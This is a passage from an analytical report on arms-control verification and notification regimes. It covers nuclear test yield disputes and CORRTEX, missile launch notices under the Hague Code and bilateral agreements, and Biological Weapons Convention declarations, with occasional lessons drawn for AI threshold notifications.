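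Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine reached the same conclusion five years later, but their article is not independent confirmation. Van der Vink had directed the Office's study. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group that had arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Kazakh test site. Their article also argues for further limits on testing. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the charges on a failure to account for geology. The most persuasive support came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had its own interest in testing because it used test data to certify new warheads. Its statistical studies found that the Soviets were observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

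### What a factor of two means

Much of the argument in Congress was about how accurate the yield estimates were. Seismologists express accuracy as an uncertainty factor. With a factor of 2, the true yield is between half and twice the best estimate 95% of the time. The factors below come from the Office of Technology Assessment, and the ranges are calculated from them.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range around an estimate of 150 kilotons |
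|---|---|---|
| P waves recorded abroad, as US officials described their methods | 2 | 75–300 |
| Several types of wave combined, without calibration | 1.6 to 1.5 | 94–240 to 100–225 |
| Several types of wave combined, at a calibrated site | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX, a cable near the explosion (above 50 kilotons) | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Radiochemical analysis | 1.1 | 136–165 |

Combining types of wave reduces uncertainty because their random errors are independent and partly cancel. If each of n methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√n. Two methods with a factor of 2 each give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. Averaging cannot remove a systematic error, such as a wrong bias correction, because the error pushes every estimate in the same direction. Calibration accounts for the improvement from 1.5 to 1.3.

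A defence official told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might actually be 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton explosion has only a 1-in-40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less, and an equal chance of being estimated above 600. A cheating state could not control the direction of the error, and its risk of exposure would grow with every test. This argument is strong for a sustained programme of oversized tests but weaker for a single one. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the risk of a single undetected breach because they thought such a breach would bring little military advantage.

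Van der Vink and Paine also accuse opponents of a complete test ban of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay one. They cite Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some people in government welcomed the limitations of CORRTEX. CORRTEX needs a cable beside a known explosion, so it would be useless for finding secret tests under a complete ban, and time spent on it would postpone demands for one. That would help explain why the charges against the Soviet Union continued after several technical reviews found no basis for them. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

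### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

President Ronald Reagan wanted a new verification protocol based on CORRTEX. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, supporters turned to this kind of measurement because distant seismometers seemed too inaccurate.

To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface measure how fast the cable shortens. This gives the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a larger explosion. The engineers have to know the properties of the rock and the position of the bomb precisely. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the crushing point changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

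In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada, where the American CORRTEX method measured an American test at about 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department declared that the explosion had complied with the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported with some amusement that the American method had put the American test over the limit, while the Soviet seismometers that US specialists called unreliable had shown the planned 140 kilotons.

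The readings were consistent with a lawful test, because CORRTEX had an error of about 30%. But to defend their own test, American officials now had to argue, as others had about Soviet tests, that a reading slightly over the limit does not prove a violation.

The second explosion took place at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. American equipment measured its yield, so calibration no longer depended entirely on Soviet figures. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of the experiments led to ratification.

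Outside scientists could not use the result because the US government refused to publish it or the yields of five earlier tests that Moscow had supplied. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviet Union had agreed to publication, though the former US negotiator said the two sides never reached an agreement on it. Independent researchers had to rely on a 1989 Soviet journal article that listed the yields of many past explosions. A Norwegian station had recorded suitable seismic waves from four of the more recent ones, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within about 30%. This is encouraging, but four explosions are a very small sample.

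### The 1990 procedure

CORRTEX affected what states had to declare as well as how they measured yields. Foreign engineers needed months to ship equipment and install cables, so the testing state had to announce an explosion long before it happened. The 1990 protocol (copy held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) therefore required the two governments to exchange a fixed sequence of messages through special communication centres in Washington and Moscow.

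The dates below are for an imaginary test with a planned yield of 45 kilotons on 1 December.

| Date | Message |
|---|---|
| By 1 June of the previous year | The testing state forecasts how many tests above 35 kilotons, and how many above 50, it will hold in the coming calendar year. |
| By 15 May (200 days before the test) | It gives the planned date, location, depth and rock type. It also answers two questions: is the planned yield above 35 kilotons (yes), and is it above 50 (no)? |
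| Within 20 days of receiving the notice | The other side replies once, stating whether it will verify the test and by which methods. |
| By 3 August (120 days before) | If the other side has chosen to verify, the testing state sends detailed geological data. |
| By 29 November (48 hours before) | The testing state gives the planned time to the nearest second. After the test it reports the actual time to a tenth of a second. |
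| Until one year after the test | The other side may ask for clarification of anything in these messages and must receive an answer within 30 days. |

The annual forecast helps the other side to plan its staff and equipment. The testing state must report any change in it immediately.

The two answers matter because the verifying state may inspect tests above 35 kilotons and measure those above 50. To measure a test, it may use CORRTEX or a similar method, record the explosion at agreed seismic stations inside the testing state, or do both. It may inspect a test above 50 kilotons only if it does not use CORRTEX or a similar method. After replying, it cannot change its choice unless the testing state moves the test by more than one minute of latitude or longitude or raises the planned yield above 50 kilotons.

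The 120-day data package covers the density, porosity and water content of the rock, with a map of the area. It also covers underground cavities, because an explosion in a large cavity can produce a much weaker tremor. The testing state must report known cavities near the bomb that are larger than 1,000 cubic metres for an inspection, or larger than one cubic metre for a cable measurement. For a cable measurement, it must also supply drawings of the outside of the canister that holds the bomb.

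Now suppose the testing state decides on 1 September that it needs 60 kilotons instead of 45. It must report the change at once, and the other side has 20 days to choose again. If the other side asks on 21 September to measure the explosion, the test cannot take place before 20 March, 180 days later, unless both sides agree to an earlier date. The delay gives the verifying side as much time as it would have had after replying to a normal notice. It also discourages the testing state from declaring a low yield first and raising it once the other side has decided not to come.

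### Why the duties begin far below the limit

Requiring states to declare only tests above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit would have been useless, because a state would have had to announce its own violation. The two governments needed a threshold that lawful tests would regularly reach. The 50-kiloton threshold also suited the technology for measuring yields, because the Reagan administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX only above that yield.

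The gap between 50 and 150 kilotons also makes a false declaration easier to detect. To keep foreign engineers away from a test above the 150-kiloton limit, a state would have to declare a planned yield of 50 kilotons or less. Even with an uncertainty factor of 2, foreign seismic measurements would put a 150-kiloton explosion below 50 kilotons only about once in a thousand times, provided the bias correction is right. If the duty to admit foreign engineers had begun at 140 kilotons, a state could have declared 135, tested at 160 and blamed the difference on measurement error.

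A state could avoid cable measurements under the lower trigger by keeping all its tests just under 50 kilotons, so the protocol gave the other side the right to a minimum number of measurements. If a state held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could still measure two of its largest planned tests. From the sixth year, the minimum fell to one. Each state had to declare in its annual forecast whether it would hold enough tests to satisfy this right. Under the protocol, the extra measurements were meant to build confidence and improve each side's own monitoring, so they also provided continuing calibration data.

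Throughout this sequence, the testing state declares only which of three bands the planned yield falls into: up to 35 kilotons, above 35 and up to 50, or above 50. From the band, the other side learns which rights it has but little about the weapon. Using bands is one of several ways to limit what a declaration reveals. Under the 1974 protocol, the parties were to declare exact yields, but only for a few tests they had already carried out.

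Bands also save both sides much correspondence. A state that changes its plan from 60 to 140 kilotons need not report the new yield, because the other side already has the right to measure the explosion. Declarations concern the planned yield, so a state that plans a 45-kiloton test and declares it honestly has still answered correctly if the yield turns out to be 52 kilotons. However, when a result falls close to the boundary between two bands, foreign seismologists cannot tell a lie from an inaccurate prediction.

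### Few tests to declare

By the time the procedure was ready, the two countries had largely stopped conducting tests that it covered. Van der Vink and Paine count about 220 American and 278 Soviet underground explosions in the 14 years between the start of the limit and ratification. The new verification rights applied only to tests from 29 June 1991, 200 days after the treaty entered into force. The Soviet Union had held its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so no Soviet test went through the procedure.

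The United States held "over a dozen" tests between that date and September 1992, when Congress voted for a moratorium. The verification rights did not cover tests before 29 June 1991, or later tests with planned yields of 35 kilotons or less unless they counted towards the guaranteed minimum. The procedure therefore covered a dozen or so explosions at most, all of them American, and Moscow never had to tell Washington which band a real test belonged to.

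## Advance notice of missile and rocket launches

Moscow never had to use the 1990 procedure for announcing nuclear tests, but it has sent Washington notices of missile launches for almost four decades. Other rival states have since agreed to exchange such notices, and the Hague Code extended the practice to most of the world's governments. Each notice is just a few lines long and is useful only if it reaches radar officers before the launch.

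### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norway launched a rocket carrying scientific instruments. Russian radar operators reportedly mistook it for an American submarine-launched missile heading for Moscow. Russian forces went on alert automatically, and staff readied President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realised what the rocket was. Maitre's (2023) paper on the Hague Code of Conduct (HCoC), *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*, reports that Norway had announced the launch but the Russian Foreign Ministry failed to pass the notice on.

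The message therefore got lost inside the government that received it. A treaty requiring Norway to give more detail or earlier notice would not have helped. An AI threshold notification could fail in the same way if it went to a foreign ministry whose staff did not know which specialists needed it.

The United States and the Soviet Union already had a safer route for their own notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed in 1987 to open in both capitals. Translators and experts at the centers exchange messages required by arms control agreements. But Norway was not part of that arrangement, and the superpowers' launch agreement did not cover research rockets.

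The scare strengthened interest in more ambitious arrangements. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that the American and Russian governments signed in 2000 for a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. A second agreement that year would have required notices before and after every space launch and every launch of a ballistic missile that travelled more than 500 kilometres and climbed higher than 500 kilometres.

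The centre never opened. The two governments argued about funding, tax and legal liability, and then about American missile defences in Europe. By early 2008 the Russian government had released the building site for another purpose, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*.

### One notice under the Hague Code

Suppose a subscribing state plans to launch a satellite in the first week of March. An official logs in to a restricted website, which Austria runs for all the subscribers, and fills in a short form. Maitre lists its fields, which for this launch might contain:

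- **General class:** space launch vehicle
- **Launch area:** the state's coastal launch site
- **Launch window:** 2 to 6 March
- **Planned direction:** east
- **Single or multiple launches:** single

The form also has a reference number and space for additional information. All the other subscribers can read the notice immediately, but each government has to pass it to its own early-warning service. If satellites detect a rocket igniting at that site on 3 March and radar then tracks it eastwards, the operators have good reason to think it is the announced launch. The United States and Russia can follow a missile from ignition to impact, but a country without such sensors has to rely much more on the notice.

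The Code encourages states to send notices as early as possible but sets no deadline. It also lacks an agreed definition of which launches states must announce. Some subscribers leave missiles with a range below 500 kilometres out of their notices, and practice varies for sounding rockets, which carry instruments to high altitude without putting anything into orbit. A launch like Norway's could therefore go unannounced without clearly breaking the Code.

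Brockmann and Héau point out in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that nobody verifies the notices. A state that sees an unannounced launch can ask the launching state about it directly or raise it at the annual meeting, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019).

The annual declarations do not provide much of a check either. In the text that SIPRI reprinted, each state reports how many missiles it launched in the previous year "as declared in conformity with the pre-launch notification mechanism". A state that followed this wording could leave a launch out of both its notices and its annual total, and the two figures would still match.

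### Three agreements between pairs of rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their launch agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988. It has six short articles, and FAS reproduces the full text. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 2005, and so did China and Russia in 2009. The table compares these agreements with the Code, using Alberque and colleagues' account of the two later ones.

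| Agreement | Lead time | Content | Legal force | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States–Soviet Union, 1988 | At least 24 hours; notice stays valid for four days | Date, launch area and impact area | Binding, with no end date; a party must give 12 months' notice to leave | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles |
| Hague Code, 2002 | No deadline | General class, launch window, launch area and direction | Politically binding | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, without agreed definitions |
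| India–Pakistan, 2005 | At least 72 hours before a five-day launch window | Launch window, with separate warnings to aircraft and ships | Binding; five years at first, then renewable | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, except those fired from submerged submarines |
| China–Russia, 2009 | Between 24 hours and 30 days; notice stays valid for 14 days | Class, launch area, date and time; impact area for missiles, direction for space rockets; a second notice within 48 hours after launch | Binding; runs until December 2030 | Missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in specified directions, broadly towards the other country; all space rockets |

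The impact area is more useful to a radar crew than a general direction, because the crew can compare it with the missile's track. Under the 1988 agreement, the launching state decides how large an area to declare. For a submarine launch, the state only has to name the sea or the quarter of an ocean it will launch from, so it doesn't reveal the submarine's exact position.

Russia wanted its agreement with China because China usually fires its long-range test missiles to the north or north-east, towards Russian territory. But during the agreement's first five years, each side could keep secret one launch it would otherwise have had to announce, and after that two a year. Russian officers who see an unannounced Chinese missile therefore cannot conclude that China has broken the agreement.

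Besides exchanging information, India and Pakistan agreed not to launch test missiles within 40 kilometres of their border or let them land within 75 kilometres of it. Alberque and colleagues report that compliance has been patchy, citing interviews with senior officials in both capitals. Each side complained that the other had failed to announce some launches. Outsiders cannot easily check these complaints.

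On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India did not use its hotlines to alert Pakistan, and acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later. None of the four arrangements covers cruise missiles, which fly under power like aircraft, whereas ballistic missiles coast for most of their flight after an initial push. Maitre cites the incident as a reason to reconsider this gap. However, a duty to announce planned tests would not have helped Pakistan, which needed to be notified of an accidental launch.

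### Who subscribes and who reports

The Hague Code had 93 subscribing states when it began in 2002 and 143 by November 2022, according to *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022). The total has since reached 145. Later subscribers with their own ballistic missiles include India, which joined in June 2016.

In 2005 only about a third of subscribing states submitted an annual declaration. The subscribers had introduced a simplified "nil form" in 2004 for states with little or nothing to report, and the website later made filing easier. Within a few years more than two thirds were submitting declarations. The increase came mainly from states without missiles, though it is hard to tell how much was due to the form and how much to the website.

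An overall filing rate is a poor measure of how many states with ballistic missiles file declarations. Brockmann and Héau report that at least 27 states had ballistic missiles in 2022, several of them outside the Code, so well over 100 of the 143 subscribers had none to declare. Those subscribers alone could have produced a two-thirds filing rate, which requires about 95 declarations.

Maitre and Meyzonnade assess the states with missiles or space rockets separately and call their record "perfectly satisfactory", but give no figure. Their project at the Foundation for Strategic Research, a French think tank, receives EU money to support the Code. Their judgement may be right, but outsiders cannot check it because the filing rates are confidential.

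A nil form still has some value because it is a definite statement that other states can compare with other evidence. If a state submits nothing, others do not know whether it has no missiles or ignored the request. Missing returns under the Biological Weapons Convention create the same difficulty.

Attendance at the annual meetings has also been modest. NTI records 67 delegations in 2014 and 63 in 2015, roughly half the membership. Voting for the Code at the United Nations takes governments less effort, and in December 2022, 167 states supported a General Assembly resolution in its favour, more than had subscribed to it.

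### The American and Russian record

For most of the Code's first decade, its two largest missile powers, the United States and Russia, did not both send launch notices. The United States submitted annual declarations, but it had said in 2002 that it would start sending launch notices only when its planned joint system with Russia was working. That system never began operating, so the United States sent no notices during those years.

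Russia began sending notices in 2004 and suspended them on 1 January 2008. It did not announce the suspension publicly, because the Code's exchanges are confidential, but several foreign officials confirmed it to Arms Control Today. They said Russia acted partly because other subscribers had rejected a proposal to make notices and annual declarations more optional. Russia had argued that this change would attract countries such as China, India, Iran and Pakistan to the Code. It also objected that some subscribers, most obviously the United States, were not sending notices.

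These complaints are in tension, since Russia wanted weaker duties but also blamed others for treating the existing ones as optional. Still, it had a fair point about reciprocity. According to Arab News, its foreign ministry complained that many subscribers "chronically" failed to keep their promises and that about half submitted no annual declaration. In 2009, Gormley blamed both powers for failing to carry out duties he considered modest.

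Washington and Moscow continued to send each other notices under the 1988 agreement throughout the dispute. The suspension therefore mainly affected other subscribers, which had no separate right to Russian notices. Officials named France, Japan, Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries that had sent notices through the Code, and expected such countries to continue.

In May 2010 the United States told the other subscribers that it would announce its commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority of" its intercontinental and submarine-launched missile tests. It did not explain which tests it would leave out. Officials told the Associated Press that the first notices had already gone out, including one for the space shuttle Atlantis, which lifted off on 14 May. Alberque and colleagues date the first notices to June. They say the United States wanted to encourage Russia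 to resume its own notices, and one senior diplomat expected Russia to do so.

Alberque and colleagues consider it impossible to judge from public sources how fully either country has complied since then. In August 2026, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium described both as fulfilling their duties under the Code and the 1988 agreement. Neither source gives a count of notices and launches.

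### States and missiles outside the Code

China, Iran, Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Israel and Syria have all stayed out of the Code. Some of the reluctance stems from its first draft, which came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missile technology. Critics regarded the group as a cartel protecting the West's technological lead. Opening the Code to every country was partly a response to that criticism, but the governments whose missiles most worried the drafters still did not join.

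China's absence leaves a particularly large gap. The US Defense Department counted roughly 135 Chinese ballistic missile tests in 2021, according to Arms Control Today's *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*. Alberque and colleagues report that this was more than the rest of the world combined. Even if every subscriber had sent every notice that year, the Code would have covered less than half of the world's ballistic missile tests.

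Alberque and colleagues suggest that China avoids a launch agreement with the United States partly because American intelligence would learn from a notice when and where to watch. They also think China may not want to draw attention to how often it tests. China does publish warnings to aircraft and ships before many launches. The warnings mark an area to avoid for a certain time, but need not identify the hazard as a missile.

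The Code's coverage is also falling behind because it leaves out cruise missiles. Between 2002 and 2022, the number of countries with ballistic missiles fell from 34 to 27, while the number with cruise missiles rose from 3 to at least 25, according to Brockmann and Héau. The United States opposed including cruise missiles when the Code was drafted. In 2022, several countries again asked to include them and to define more clearly which launches need a notice, but the subscribers could not agree. Drafters of an AI agreement would risk the same problem if they based the duty to notify on how developers build models today and left no practical way to update it.

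### China's Pacific tests of 2024 and 2026

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test over international waters since 1980. China said it had informed the relevant countries, which press reports listed as the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Japan disputed that all the countries concerned had received notice, according to Semafor's *China test-fires first intercontinental ballistic missile in decades* (2024). Leaders in French Polynesia were disappointed not to have heard in advance.

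Bloomberg Law's *US Hails Early Notice of China ICBM Test to Avoid Miscalculation* (2024) quotes a Pentagon spokeswoman who called China's advance notice of the test "a step in the right direction". She said the United States had asked China to send notices more regularly. Janes reported that China's public warnings to pilots appeared only hours before the launch, but the Pentagon did not say how far in advance China had notified it.

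Washington was much more critical after China's submarine missile test of 6 July 2026. A State Department official complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail, falling short of the standards of the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Straits Times' *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test*. In August another American official told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the countries China informed had received "only two hours' notice at best".

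According to *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026), China's representative answered that China had informed the United States and others in advance and had taken reasonable precautions. China also maintained that its earlier notices had been voluntary and that neither they nor the Hague Code obliged it to do more.

China had a strong legal case. The Code sets no deadline for giving notice, so even a subscriber could have sent the same notice without being late. In August, 41 governments asked for at least 24 hours' warning, which went further than the Code that many of them cited as a model. But China had already accepted that minimum for the launches covered by its agreement with Russia.

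The two tests also show why an agreed standard is useful. Without one, we can't tell from the praise in 2024 and the criticism in 2026 whether China's notices had become worse. China may have given less warning the second time, but the Trump administration was also pressing it to discuss limits on its growing nuclear arsenal. If the two governments had agreed on a minimum notice period, they could at least have argued about whether China had met it.

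More detail might also have helped identify the missile and where it landed. Taiwan identified the missile as a JL-2, while a Chinese state newspaper quoted an expert who thought it was probably the newer JL-3. Published reports of where it landed ranged from waters near Solomon Islands to an area about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. A notice in the 1988 format would have given the planned impact area, but it would not have settled which missile China was testing, because that format does not require the model's name.

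### Launch notices after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Russia stopped implementing it on 28 February 2023, a year after beginning its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States then stopped the twice-yearly exchange of data on nuclear forces that the treaty required. Two days after the United States announced this, a senior Russian diplomat said that Russia would continue to give it advance notice of missile launches, according to Hype Fresh's *Russia Will Continue to Give the US Advance Notice About Its Missile Tests*.

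Russia could make this distinction because the launch notices did not depend on New START. Negotiators first discussed them as part of an earlier strategic arms treaty, START I, but in May 1988 moved them into a separate agreement that has no end date. START I, completed in 1991, required more information about each test, including the name of the missile type and details of the signals the missile would transmit in flight. Those requirements lapsed in December 2009 and New START did not carry them over, but the simpler notices under the 1988 agreement continued.

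Russia has also used the channel outside routine testing. In November 2024 it notified the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice could reduce the risk of Washington mistaking the attack for one on the United States or its allies.

The United States and Russia kept their duty to announce launches after New START, which limited their arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. In May the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), observed in *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct* that no treaty now limited the acquisition or use of missiles. Three months after the treaty expired, Alberque and colleagues concluded that both sides were still following the 1988 agreement, because neither had accused the other of stopping. This is weak evidence on its own, since the notices are confidential and a government might have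 reasons to keep quiet about a lapse. The Consortium's August statement that the two countries were fulfilling the agreement supports that conclusion.

Brockmann and Héau report that states also kept exchanging launch notices under the Code after Russia invaded Ukraine. The war did disrupt the Code's annual meeting in May 2022, when delegates walked out. The meeting ended a day early because delegates could not agree on whether the public statement should mention the invasion.

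Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest bilateral agreements last longer than broad and intrusive ones. The contrast between the 1988 agreement and the failed joint centre supports this. But modesty alone did not protect the Code. Russia stopped sending notices under it in 2008, though they were no more demanding than those it still sent to Washington. The bilateral agreement had the advantage of giving Russia American notices in return, which the Code did not.

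US-China relations offer less reason for confidence. China broke off all defence contacts with the United States in August 2022, and most senior contacts did not resume until after a summit in November 2023. The Pentagon believes China uses such contacts to reward or punish American behaviour. China extended its launch agreement with Russia in 2020, but the two countries were on good terms and have not had a serious break since the agreement began.

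## Annual declarations of biological laboratories, and why many are missing

Governments can use radar to check a missile launch notice, but they have no comparable instrument for checking the annual returns that members of the Biological Weapons Convention submit about their laboratories. Many members have rarely or never filed a return, and few officials read the ones that are filed.

### Forms in place of inspectors

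The convention allows research for peaceful purposes, including protection against disease and biological attack. Such research can be hard to tell apart from weapons work, because a laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine needs much the same equipment as one that grows them for a weapon. The convention had no inspectors, so at a review conference in 1986 its members agreed to exchange information to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They chose four subjects: high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists.

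Experts from 39 states met in Geneva in spring 1987 to work out the details, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). They set a deadline of 15 April, which still applies, for returns covering the previous calendar year. The UN Secretariat said that its regular budget would not fund the system, and the members did not explicitly promise to fund it themselves. Until 2006, UN staff compiled the returns exactly as they arrived, in a mixture of six languages, and sent the members a printed document, typically more than 1,000 pages long. The staff had no explicit authority to chase missing returns or help governments prepare them.

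In 1991 the members expanded the system to cover biological defence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. They also added a cover sheet on which a state could tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". Later in the 1990s they began to negotiate a binding protocol to strengthen the convention. Some experts have argued that they did so partly because the early declarations were so little use. The talks collapsed in 2001, and the forms remained the convention's only formal means of transparency.

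Since 2007 the Implementation Support Unit, a small UN office in Geneva, has collected the declarations, posted them online and sent reminders three months before the deadline. The members dropped the form about contacts between scientists in 2011, but most of the questions date from 1991 or earlier. Daniel Feakes, who heads the unit, reminded the members in August 2025 that the declarations were never meant for judging compliance, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2025).

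### What a return contains

| Form | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cover sheet, with the "nothing to declare" boxes |
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories with very high safety standards |
| A, part 2 | National biological defence programmes |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | Publication of relevant research |
| E | Laws and regulations |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes |
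| G | Vaccine production plants |

Form A is the most important for judging what a country could do with dangerous microbes. Suppose an imaginary state has five relevant sites:

- **A national virus laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest of four levels of containment.** The state declares it in part 1 of Form A, with its name, location and a general description of its work.
- **An army institute that develops anthrax treatments.** This belongs in part 2, as part of a defence programme.
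- **A university laboratory that alters influenza viruses at biosafety level 3.** The return may not mention it.
- **A factory that makes measles vaccine for children.** The state declares it in Form G.
- **A factory that makes vaccine for cattle.** Form G covers only human vaccines, so the state can leave it out.

A state could complete every form honestly and still omit some of its most sensitive research. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports that several experts said much work with dangerous microbes does not need level 4 containment. But a country with a large research sector could have too many lower-level laboratories to list. Some experts suggested asking for descriptions of research programmes instead. These might also be more useful than staff numbers or laboratory space, because modern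 biotechnology lets small teams do work that once required large-scale production.

Part 2 is also open to different readings, because governments disagree about what counts as biological defence. A 2018 working paper proposed clarifying that the form covers civilian as well as military programmes. Without that clarification, two countries with similar research could submit quite different returns, and a reader might wrongly suspect the one that declared more.

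### How many states file

The unit's figures show that participation was low for a long time and then rose steadily. The table's totals for 2023 and 2024 come from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of a series of independent reports on the convention's meetings.

| Year | Returns | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | Under half |
| 1991 | 43 | Under half |
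| 1996 | 52 | Under half |
| 2003 | 35 | Under half |
| 2007 | 66 | Under half |
| 2016 | 83 | Under half |
| 2021 | 92 | 50% |
| 2023 | 106 | 56–58% |
| 2024 | 113 | 60–62% |
| 2025, to mid-August | 102 | 54% |

The convention had 183 members in January 2022 and 189 in August 2025. The percentages for 2023 and 2024 are ranges calculated from those two totals. By August 2025, members had submitted 14 more declarations than at the same point in 2024, and Feakes expected the final total to set another record.

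Sources differ slightly on the totals. Shearer and colleagues count 104 returns for 2023, not 106. They leave out second versions, such as a translation or a restricted copy, from Belgium, Canada, Tajikistan and the United States, but adding those four would bring their total to 108, so duplicates alone do not explain the difference. The total also depends on the date of the count. BWPP (2023), the network that publishes the CBW Events reports, recorded that the unit had received only 100 returns by 30 November that year. Duplicates probably affect the unit's own figures as well, since it reported receiving 437 documents between 2017 and 2021, but its yearly totals for those years add up to 417.

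The returns probably cover more of the world's large biological research programmes than the 50% filing rate suggests. The United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, Brazil and the larger western European countries all filed in 2021, while many of the states that didn't were small or poor. But some populous countries were also missing. Indonesia filed nothing from 2017 to 2021, and Viet Nam had never filed by the end of 2021.

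Regular filing does not show that a state is honest either. Nine states submitted a return in each of the first 35 years. One was Russia, whose early returns, submitted by the Soviet Union, were deliberately false.

### Why states do not file

The Johns Hopkins researchers interviewed 53 people in 37 sessions between May 2023 and January 2024. Thirty-eight worked on or with national delegations, and 15 were independent experts. The researchers did not attribute comments to individuals, so that people could speak freely. They sorted the material under 73 thematic codes and focused on themes that came up in at least ten interviews, plus some they had chosen in advance.

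This method is good at finding the range of complaints but cannot show how common each one is among the convention's members. The researchers approached more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries but got participants from only 24. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that filed regularly, three with states that had recently begun, and only two with states that had hardly ever or never filed. The study is therefore better evidence of how filers explain other countries' failure to file than of the non-filers' own reasons. Non-filers have also told the Implementation Support Unit little about why they do not take part.

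Some interviewees did not think states had to file declarations. The members described the measures in 1986 as "politically binding", and delegations still disagree about whether this creates an obligation. Delegations that think so point out that the members adopted the measures by consensus at review conferences, just as they agree on annual financial contributions and meeting dates. Others answer that filing is voluntary because the measures are not in the treaty.

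The wording of later decisions makes the dispute harder to settle. In 1986 the members said states "are to implement" the measures, but later conferences "urged" or "called upon" them to participate. The starting date is also unclear. When Germany asked in August 2025 which year a new member's first return should cover, Feakes had no precise answer.

*Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that several delegations at that meeting wanted to end the argument by making returns mandatory. But some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed would accept a legal duty only as part of a wider verification system, which the members have failed to agree on for decades. A legal duty would also do little to help governments that want to file but cannot collect the information.

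For those governments the first return is usually the hardest, because an official has to find out which laboratories, ministries and companies do relevant work and then persuade them to answer questions. In later years the official can update the previous return. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit surveyed about 60 officials who prepare returns. A third of them spent more than two weeks preparing a return, and nearly half said they needed guidance or substantial help. Feakes also reported that in many countries these officials have no legal authority to demand information from other bodies. A government would have the same difficulty with an AI threshold notification if it could not compel a private developer to report its test results.

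Figures from Shearer and colleagues give some support to the idea that the first return is the main barrier. Of the 128 states that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 (69%) filed in at least half of the following years. Excluding the states that had filed consistently since the early years, the figure is 54 out of 90 (60%). Helping a reluctant state to file once may still not turn it into a regular filer, because the states that managed a first return on their own may have been better organised or more willing from the start. Several states had filed once and stopped, and North Korea's only return by 2021 dated from the system's early years.

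The people interviewed also described a vicious circle. When many states do not file, the returns give an incomplete picture of the world's laboratories, so governments see less reason to spend time filing their own, and the next year's returns are no more useful.

This is plausible, but it does not fit the recent figures very well. Returns rose from 78 in 2017 to 113 in 2024, although the forms did not change and nobody was newly assigned to analyse them. Governments may also file for benefits that do not depend on anyone abroad reading the return. Many delegations told the researchers that preparing a return helped them understand their own laboratories and find gaps in their laws, and poorer countries hoped that it would lead to foreign assistance.

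### Late returns

Sixty-seven states met the April deadline in 2025, up from 39 in 2020. Even so, about a third of the returns received by mid-August were late. Of the 113 returns in 2024, 25 arrived after mid-August, at least four months late.

A delay of a few months matters little for an entry about a long-established laboratory, but it matters more for a new programme. A laboratory that opens on 1 January 2025 need not appear in a return until 15 April 2026, more than 15 months later, so even a return filed on time gives no advance warning of the opening. The forms have largely lost their purpose for outbreaks, because public health networks and the press usually report them long before the annual deadline.

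### Incomplete returns

The participation figures count partial and full returns alike. The convention sets no minimum content, so a state that submits a single form counts as having filed. Some of the recent rise may therefore come from returns with little content, and the totals cannot show how many such returns there are.

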